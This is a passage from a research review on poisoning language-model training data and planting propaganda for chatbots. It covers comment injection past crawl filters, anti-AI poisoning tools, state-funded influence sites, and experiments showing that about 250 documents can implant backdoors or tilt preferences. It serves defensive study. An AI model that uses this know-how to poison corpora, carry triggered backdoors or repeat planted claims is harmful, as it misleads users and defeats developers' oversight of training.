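The real number of attempts would probably be higher, partly because the 3.4 per cent includes pages where commenters need an account. In a larger count from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, had forms that did not require an account. If the same proportion held in their sample, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03 per cent, and an attacker who did not register accounts would need about 820,000 attempts. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some comments before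 a crawler arrived, and the next crawl would miss some of the pages.

Nobody has measured those losses, because the researchers did not post on live sites. Instead, they installed WordPress, the most common comment platform, on their own machines and posted comments automatically. The comments appeared in both the page's code and the extracted text. This confirms the route works technically, but a default installation with no moderator is an easy target.

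The estimate also comes from a single filtering pipeline. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three text extractors on the same pages and applied the same filters to each output. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39 per cent passed with more than one. A developer using the same filters but a different extractor could therefore have an inclusion rate well above or below 0.13 per cent.

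The wording of the comments made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise false claims over several rounds, using feedback from the pipeline, but the claims did not survive filtering significantly more often. The filters score whole pages, so the article above a comment probably matters more than the comment.

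A crawler's signed record of origin would correctly give the address of the blog where it found the comment. But the blog's owner did not write the comment, and the record would not identify who did. A developer who trusted the blog would be trusting everyone who had ever commented on it.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertising networks also let strangers pay to put content on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. About 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

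The researchers then reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose text the extractor could not read. The little text it could read came from Google's automatic topic links or stray code, not from advertisers. The researchers did not test sponsored articles, which publishers approve individually and which look like ordinary text to a crawler.

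Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages that had passed the filters. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2 per cent of the documents. The content of harmful answers survived in 70 per cent, but the trigger phrase meant to activate them survived in only 6.7 per cent. Claims that one company or product was better than its rival survived in 65.3 per cent.

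Rewriting text helps defend against backdoors that depend on an exact string, but it works poorly against attempts to tilt a model's values, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim. In the paper's training runs, comments of this kind shifted models towards the favoured company.

### Planted text in real crawls

Some people already serve bad text to AI crawlers on purpose, so researchers can look for it without planting any. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools built by opponents of AI. Poison Fountain generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can redirect crawlers to it. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages.

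The researchers used Reddit posts to identify eight sites serving such material. Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three of these sites. Most came from Nepenthes, and 14 came from Poison Fountain. The archives had no documents from the other five sites for ordinary reasons, such as the sites blocking crawlers.

They also searched part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. The two crawls they checked had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and one was in FineWeb. When they ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters, 3 per cent passed, which is close to the one in 36 found in the real dataset. This is some of the best evidence that simulated filtering can predict what happens to real planted text.

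Survival varied greatly between pipelines, as these percentages from Zhang and colleagues show:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |

DCLM's filters reject Poison Fountain text, but they also reject nearly all genuine documentation. The pipelines were filtering text by its format rather than its errors. In one test, the researchers built their own maze of nonsense pages, and 91.9 per cent passed FineWeb's filters. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4 per cent passed.

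Poison Fountain's code was even harder to filter out. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5 per cent of a sample, yet 93.6 per cent of the code passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open coding model, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary GitHub code. The researchers took the code directly from the tool, so the result shows what would happen if someone uploaded it to public repositories.

These tools' developers want to waste crawlers' time or make models less accurate, and the study does not show that the tools' output changed any model's values. The researchers found the sites because the tools' developers announced them publicly, which a propagandist would be less likely to do. Propaganda also contains fewer broken functions and invented facts, so any filter that AI developers build to look for such errors would catch less of it.

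The corpora of smaller languages are easier to flood with one type of page. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, found 1,408,437 documents from a machine-generated content farm in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb. These documents made up 5.32 per cent of the Slovak part, and all came from free subdomains of Google's Firebase hosting service. They had passed the pipeline's language, quality and duplication filters. As far as anyone knows, the farm was ordinary spam.

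### Possible defences

Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text during extraction, so that a developer can drop them or filter them more strictly. Existing tools partly support this. The documentation for Trafilatura, the extractor FineWeb used, lists comments among the things it collects, and turbohtml's *From trafilatura*, a guide for programmers switching to another extractor, mentions an option to include or exclude them. Dropping comments takes little effort and would keep out text that arrives this way, wherever the software recognises it as a comment. It would also remove many useful discussions, including entire forum pages, which consist of comments.

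A developer could instead use provenance to give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. This would make an attack harder, but an attacker could still register accounts or start a website. The operators of Poison Fountain and Nepenthes published on their own sites, where a rule about comment forms would not apply. Zhang and colleagues also suggest watching for public posts that disclose such sites. They could not have traced Poison Fountain by its text alone, because it generates a new document for every visitor. They found its pages through Common Crawl's records of addresses, which is a good reason to keep such records through every stage of processing.

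Another option is to trust a claim only if it appears on many unrelated sites. Carlini and colleagues raise this for image captions, where an attacker would have to buy many domains to get a false caption accepted. It is much less promising for political claims, since propaganda networks already repeat the same article across many sites.

Website owners can also help by moderating comments and limiting how quickly one visitor can post. WordPress appeared on 85 per cent of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted, so a change to its default settings could protect a large part of the web. AI developers would benefit from these measures but do not control them.

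The remaining proposal is to compare crawls over time and flag pages where new comments have appeared. Most of the flagged comments would be genuine, so the comparison would only narrow down where developers should look, and it would miss pages that were hostile from the start. Comparing crawls works better for detecting large campaigns. The Slovak content farm was almost absent before 2022, then made up 38.7 per cent of the Slovak documents from one crawl in early 2023, a jump that is clear when its share is charted by crawl. An attacker who needed only 250 documents could avoid a visible jump by spreading them over 250 websites and several months.

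## Observed campaigns to plant material for language models

Governments and activists already publish text in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Investigators have traced who paid for some of this text and recorded chatbots repeating it. It is much harder to show that any of it changed a model's weights.

### Search or training

A planted claim can reach a chatbot's answer through retrieval or through training. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. The weights do not change, so the effect ends when the search engine stops returning the page. In training, the text changes the weights. This usually takes months, but the effect outlasts the page. Even a perfect attestation of the training data would not cover the pages a chatbot fetches later.

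The quickest way to tell the routes apart is to compare dates. A model cannot have learned a claim in training if the claim first appeared after the model's cut-off date, when its developer stopped gathering data. If the claim turns up in an answer anyway, it came from a search or the wording of the question, or the model made it up.

For older claims, a tester can switch search off and ask again. If the model still asserts the claim, the weights may be the source, but some models simply agree with leading questions. The tester therefore also needs control claims, which are similar false statements that nobody has published. Comparing a model whose cut-off came before the campaign with one whose cut-off came after gives an estimate of what training contributed:

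effect = (planted_new − control_new) − (planted_old − control_old)

Each term is the percentage of planted or control claims that one of the models asserts. Suppose the newer model asserts 12 per cent of planted claims and 5 per cent of controls, while the older one asserts 6 and 4 per cent. The estimated effect is (12 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 5 percentage points. This would not prove that the campaign was responsible, because the newer corpus might contain the same claims from politicians or from ordinary people who believed them.

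### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy and translate articles from pro-Kremlin sources. In 2024 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles that year. *Kreml, Hasbara i chatboty* (Boliński, 2026) describes a Russian operation that publishes 17,000 articles a day across 286 sites.

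In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims in a third of their answers. infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's explanation that the network was "flooding search results and web crawlers with pro-Kremlin falsehoods". This explanation covers both retrieval and training, and the one-third figure does not show how much each contributed.

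Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the idea a month later on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, then coded the 416 answers by hand.

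Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used it to support the claim. None of the 34 were answers to prompts about the three widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, citations would have appeared across all types of prompt.

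This is good evidence against a broad effect, but it does not show that planting material fails. If a propagandist writes about something nobody else covers, a search will find the propagandist's page. The researchers reply that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, so it does not seem to be targeting gaps in coverage. However, a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without targeting them.

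The source of most of the false answers in the study is also unclear. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers at each location, which works out at 14 of the 21 false answers, yet nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or agreed with the prompt. The researchers used the public web versions, with search available, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

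A later test by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation, points more clearly to retrieval. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports how models answered questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers.

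One question asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral answered yes in one run and found no evidence of it in another. Claude described finding the claim in Russian state media reports from 19 July 2026, so the claim came from search. Claude added that it had found no independent confirmation.

GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers; with it, they appeared for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 in one condition, 13 in the other), but the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Other sites may have carried the same claims. Claude sometimes searched without citing anything, so a missing citation is not evidence that a claim came from training.

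### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard had published a similar audit in 2024, on claims from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Storm-1516's material appeared on sites such as the "Boston Times", and NewsGuard counted 167 websites in the wider network posing as local news outlets. Lawfare reports that 31.75 per cent of answers in the audit repeated the claims.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives the underlying counts. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated a false claim outright and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer. The headline figure includes both groups and would be 26.7 per cent without the disclaimed answers.

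| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 57 prompts on 19 false stories | 570 | Repeating the claim, even with a disclaimer | 32% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each phrased three ways | 450 | Repeating the claim, but NewsGuard published no full coding scheme | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, three of them on widely debunked claims | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
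| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

Differences in scoring explain part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard's 2025 audit for scoring claims that a chatbot flagged as disinformation the same as claims it endorsed. In GDI's results, Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48 per cent. Those answers make up about 20 per cent of all Claude's answers and 34 per cent of Mistral's, which is still far above 5 per cent.

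The choice of questions probably explains more. GDI looked for data voids, and NewsGuard's three phrasings included a leading question and a request to write something in support of the claim. These methods measure how easily a chatbot fails under unfavourable conditions. None of the audits used a representative sample of users' real questions, so they cannot estimate how often an ordinary user sees such claims. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish aggregated data on real use.

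Sample sizes are also smaller than they look. The 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, and three of the four chatbots nearly always answered consistently when asked again. Repeating a prompt shows how much a chatbot's answers vary but reveals little about how it would respond to other claims, so a different set of 13 claims could have produced a noticeably different rate.

### Clock Tower X and the Hanover Institute

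The clearest evidence of attempts to influence chatbots comes from contracts. Clock Tower X, a company owned by Donald Trump's 2020 campaign manager, Brad Parscale, registered with the US Justice Department in September 2025 as a foreign agent for Israel. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts its contract at $46.5 million and quotes a promise of "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

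The company built ten websites and published hundreds of posts. Most of the sites attract only a few hundred visitors a month. Drop Site's tests of AI assistants involved retrieval, in which an assistant looks up web pages to answer a question. When Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. When asked for the latest news from another of the sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

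There is also evidence that Common Crawl captured the ten sites, which is the first step towards training. Drop Site used an AI model to search Common Crawl's monthly archives for the sites and checked a sample by hand, according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese-language account of the investigation. Antipov (2026), in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира*, gives the total as 912 captures between January and June 2026.

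Not every capture in Common Crawl becomes a training document, and the same page can appear in several monthly archives. If these pages passed FineWeb's filters as often as the ordinary crawled pages in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 80 of the 912 captures would remain before duplicates were removed. Well-formatted articles might pass more often.

Drop Site calls the captures "a drop in the bucket" but argues that very few documents can manipulate a model. It bases this argument on Souly and colleagues' experiment with a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. Installing such a backdoor is quite different from changing a model's opinions on a war that thousands of other pages discuss.

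Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) says chatbots were "successfully trained" on the sites, but the captures show only that the pages were available for training. The sites' addresses are public, so any developer that kept the addresses of its training pages could partly settle the question by counting how many came from these ten sites and publishing the number.

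Politico exposed a related project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, on 14 August 2026. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) found no legal entity of that name, no address and no named staff. Between 6 and 14 August the institute's website published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words. All but one of the headlines opened with the kind of question people ask chatbots.

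Piro, a New York production company, ran the Hanover site on behalf of the Israeli government's advertising agency. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes two invoices, for $900,000 and $100,000. Piro's website advertises a service for influencing what chatbots write about a client. The Hanover site had a file designed to help AI systems read it. The Guardian found that the original version of this file was the standard one used by a company that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them.

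The articles were probably machine-written. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of them through the detection program GPTZero, which labelled 11 as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. 404 Media got a similar result for three articles with a different detector. Such programs make mistakes, but the site also published 73 reports on 12 and 13 August, and people would struggle to write that many in two days.

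The Hanover Institute's reports cite real organisations, including the World Bank and Amnesty International, and their slant comes largely from what they select and emphasise. The Guardian found that 88 reports cited the same study of antisemitic Facebook comments a total of 454 times, including in reports on land registration and the Gaza death toll. Hanover's own *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) examined how popular videos describe the conflict. According to Responsible Statecraft, it found 19 videos with contested claims, most of which favoured the Palestinian account.

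Piro's co-founder says the work adds accurate, sourced facts to the public record. Parscale likewise told the Washington Examiner (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*) that putting accurate information into AI systems is ethical. The dispute over whether anyone wrote these pages to bias a model is therefore partly about motive.

Origin records are more useful here because US law requires foreign agents to disclose whom they work for. Every Hanover page therefore names its sponsor in the footer, and Piro filed copies of its reports with the Justice Department. But text extractors often remove footers, so a training corpus could include a report without its disclosure. A developer would need to keep the sponsor's name as separate metadata.

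So far, the evidence shows only that chatbots have retrieved Hanover's material. Calcalist reports Politico's finding that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the site's articles, and notes that this is not the same as retraining a model. Hanover's reports went online after Common Crawl's July crawl had closed. The Guardian found 294 captures of the older Clock Tower X sites in that crawl, but none of Hanover. When the newspaper asked ChatGPT about the institute's research, the chatbot linked to four reports and warned about the controversy over their funding, so news coverage had evidently reached it by then.

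### The false video about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, a fake video appeared on X in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Texas Senate seat, of abusing him. Lead Stories contacted Zyon Lewis, whose identity the video used, and he said he was not the person in it (*Fact Check*, 2026).

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) describes how the video spread. An account created a month earlier under a stolen name and photograph posted the video. Fifteen bots shared the post at once, and then an account with 185,000 followers shared it. More than 850,000 people saw the video in the first day. Graphika, a social network analysis company, attributed it to Storm-1516 with high confidence.

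NewsGuard tested chatbots the next morning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, because the video contained such an accusation, but it would have badly misled the user. This is another reason for audits to score whether an answer explains that a claim is false.

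According to the Council's account, several language models "absorbed" the material. Training is an implausible explanation, because developers do not gather data, retrain and release a model within a day. The models probably retrieved the material while answering, and the wording of the question may have contributed. The article also acknowledges that Storm-1516 may have benefited from chatbots without targeting them.

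Storm-1516 made a similar false accusation against Minnesota governor Tim Walz in 2024. That claim is old enough to be in the training data of current models, so it would suit a test with search switched off. The test should measure whether a model presents the accusation as true, rather than whether it can describe it, because the description may come from articles debunking it.

### Activists against AI

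Some opponents of AI plant nonsense online in the hope that future models will learn from enough of it to become unreliable, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai repeatedly posted that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results included the claim that Vance had infected President Trump and that both men were dead.

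Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the wrong answer partly to the activists and partly to the AI combining unrelated sources badly. DuckDuckGo writes its answers with models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The error appeared in a search product and resembled recent Reddit posts, so retrieval is again the best explanation.

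Activist material has also reached the training dataset FineWeb, which included one of the Nepenthes pages that Zhang and colleagues traced. No one has shown that material from the government campaigns got that far.

Ordinary marketing makes deliberate planting harder to recognise. Common Crawl's *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026) offers website owners a free guide to staying visible in "the crawl that trains [AI systems]". A shoe company can follow the same advice as a government promoting a war, so a developer who excluded every page written with AI systems in mind would lose many harmless ones.

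### No confirmed tilt in a deployed model

None of these investigations showed that planted text had changed the values of a deployed model. This is some evidence against a large, crude effect. If the Pravda network had strongly influenced the weights of the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested, the chatbots would probably have supported more than 5 per cent of the claims. However, access to search may have helped correct their answers.

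A subtler bias could easily have gone unnoticed, because most of the tests checked for false statements. A model that had learned Hanover's habits of emphasis could answer every factual question correctly while consistently making one side's case sound weaker. To detect this, testers would need to ask many questions about opinions and recommendations, and compare the answers with those of a similar model that had not trained on the planted text. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison with a commercial model, because they do not know which pages its developer used.

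How reassuring a clean audit should be depends on how often it would catch a real tilt. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of a planted tilt in a particular model at 10 per cent. If an audit catches 90 per cent of such tilts and finds nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1 per cent

If the audit catches 20 per cent, the chance falls to 8 per cent. These figures assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. Researchers can't measure the real catch rate on commercial chatbots, because nobody knows which of them, if any, contain a planted tilt. Instead, they have to plant a tilt themselves and see whether auditors find it.

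## Pretraining experiments on how few poisoned documents suffice

Researchers measure how much planted text it takes to change a model by adding the text to a corpus, training a model on that corpus, and comparing that model with one trained without the planted text.

### The earlier estimate of 0.1 per cent

Early experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of it. They trained models with roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into chatbots with clean fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO).

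The researchers tried four attacks. In three, a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, a value tilt, made models favour one product over a rival or get a factual comparison wrong. After post-training, one 7-billion-parameter model still generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

Every attack except the one on harmful requests had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts containing the trigger and persisted even when the poison was 0.001 per cent of the corpus.

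These experiments could not show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount, because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens. So 0.1 per cent was always 100 million tokens, and 0.001 per cent was always one million. If attackers needed 0.1 per cent whatever the size of the dataset, large models would be fairly safe. For Olmo 3's pretraining mix, that share is almost six billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times what the Hanover Institute's website published between 6 and 14 August.

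### 72 models and 250 documents

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus by varying the corpus size while keeping the number fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 models.

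The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger string. The researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after the model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

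Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. But that can't be the whole explanation, because changing the amount of clean text for a model of the same size also made little difference.

If the number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant, attacks get easier as corpora grow, because there are more places to plant the same 250 documents. Olmo 3's mix is about 23 times larger than the largest corpus in the experiment. If 250 documents were still enough at that scale, they would make up 0.000007 per cent of the data.

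The figure of 250 is specific to this experiment. The researchers did not test any number between 100 and 250, and a different behaviour, document length or training setup could need more or fewer documents.

### The same pattern with other backdoors

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, to check whether the result held for behaviours other than producing gibberish. They continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

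The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model trains on before each update to its weights. The researchers suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Poisoned examples scattered at random through a web corpus would rarely share a batch, so this should not hinder a realistic attack.

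They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to the results shows how little the clean data mattered:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the training set and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k increases, 0.86^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 86 per cent. According to the formula, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one only summarises the range they tested.

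GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor at least 80 per cent of the time, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, had a much larger effect than the size of the training set. With 1,000 training examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An outside attacker cannot choose the learning rate, and so would not know in advance how many examples to plant.

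*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a later fine-tuning study, found a case where the amount of clean data does matter. The planted behaviour was to answer somebody called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the behaviour's peak rate stayed between 42 and 62 per cent as clean data increased to 400,000 examples.

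Too little clean data also weakened the attack in that study. As the poisoned fraction of a fixed-size training set grew, the rate of German answers rose and then fell. A small number of poisoned examples among many clean ones can therefore do more harm than an entirely poisoned dataset, and they are harder for a developer to find by sampling a supplier's data.

### What further training removes

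A backdoor planted in pretraining affects users only if it survives everything the developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the poison was mixed into the earlier batches, but they compared only three mixtures and found no clear rule. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 later clean examples reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero.

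They also imitated safety training on a small scale, using examples in which the model answered German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

These examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who did not know what an attacker had planted could not write them, unless ordinary safety training already covered the behaviour. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' attack on those refusals did not persist, but it usually does not cover questions such as which aircraft maker is better.

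Earlier evidence was more worrying. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team installed the backdoors after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. An outsider who can only publish web pages could not do this, so the experiment may overstate how durable a web-based attack would be.

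Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. They studied only simple behaviours and did not try to change a model's values. They also leave open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned data. A model with a secret loyalty has to recognise many different situations, so instilling one might well take more data than a backdoor that produces gibberish.

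### Changing a preference without a trigger

Graf and colleagues came closest to testing whether planted documents can tilt a model's values. After studying web comments, they trained models on planted comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 questions with answers that gave reasons such as safety or cost. They planted 40 in the corpus and kept 20 for testing.

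The experiments used models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Planted text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the training data. The test compared the probabilities each model gave to two answers that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped. Models trained without planted text gave the attacker's preferred answer the higher probability 52 to 55 per cent of the time. Planted text raised this by 3 to 21 percentage points.

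The paper reports planted tokens only as a share of the corpus, so the counts given here were calculated by multiplying each share by the size of the corpus. At 0.001 per cent, the smallest model was trained on about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest on about 520,000. The table lists ten of the fifteen combinations by number of planted tokens, with the shift in percentage points.

| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of corpus | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
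|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 million | 150M | 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

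Before fine-tuning, the shift follows the amount of planted text much more closely than its share of the training data. In two cases, the 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models were trained on similar amounts of planted text, and their shifts differed by less than two points, although the share was ten times higher for the smaller model. But a share of 0.001 per cent shifted the smallest model by 3 points and the largest by 11. The other five combinations also fit this pattern.

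This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poisoned data matters more than its share of the corpus. It is weaker evidence, because the larger models in this experiment always had larger corpora, so their better learning could have offset the dilution of the poisoned data.

The tilt also has no clear threshold. In the smallest model, it rose from 3 points to 9.5 with ten times as much text, and to 18.6 with another tenfold increase. Beyond a few million tokens, more text added almost nothing. An attacker who wants a slight tilt could therefore use less text than one who wants a strong tilt, and no number of documents is small enough for a developer to safely ignore.

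Document length matters when comparing these results with the 250-document backdoor. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a typical planted comment has roughly 50. At that length, 250 comments hold only about 12,500 tokens, less than half the smallest amount that Graf and colleagues tested. Planting 520,000 tokens would take about 10,400 surviving comments. At Graf and colleagues' estimated inclusion rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about eight million random pages, or post about 260,000 comments on pages that accept them.

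A website full of long articles would reach that amount sooner. The Hanover Institute's 124 reports contain roughly 750,000 tokens, enough to shift these small models by more than 11 points if every report had argued for the same car brand and survived filtering. The actual reports cover many subjects, and the rest of the web contains far more text about Israel than about whether Citroëns are more comfortable than Renaults.

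When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general chat and safety examples with no poison in them, the larger models lost most of their shift. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. All the remaining shifts in those two models were under 4 points, and some could be noise because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies.

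After fine-tuning, the amount of planted text no longer predicts the size of the shift. With about 2.7 million planted tokens, the smallest model kept a shift of 7.4 points, while the 709-million-parameter model kept only 2.7. The format of the comments also mattered more after fine-tuning. Comments without question and answer labels, which look most like ordinary writing, caused almost no lasting shift in the two largest models, while comments marked "Q:" and "A:" still shifted them by 2 to 3 points.

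A shift of 2 or 3 points would be hard for an auditor to notice, but it could still matter in a chatbot with a billion users. It is unknown whether a model as large as a commercial chatbot's would keep even a shift this small, because the largest model in these experiments has 1.3 billion parameters and had much shorter post-training.

### Why a small share can have a large effect

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how poisoned data affects a model's general performance rather than whether a particular attack succeeds. They trained models on corpora containing gibberish or unexpected switches into French, then measured how much worse the models predicted ordinary text.

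A simple argument suggests that a small amount of poison should do very little harm. Let ε be the poison's share of the data and θ the model's weights. Training then minimises a weighted average of two losses:

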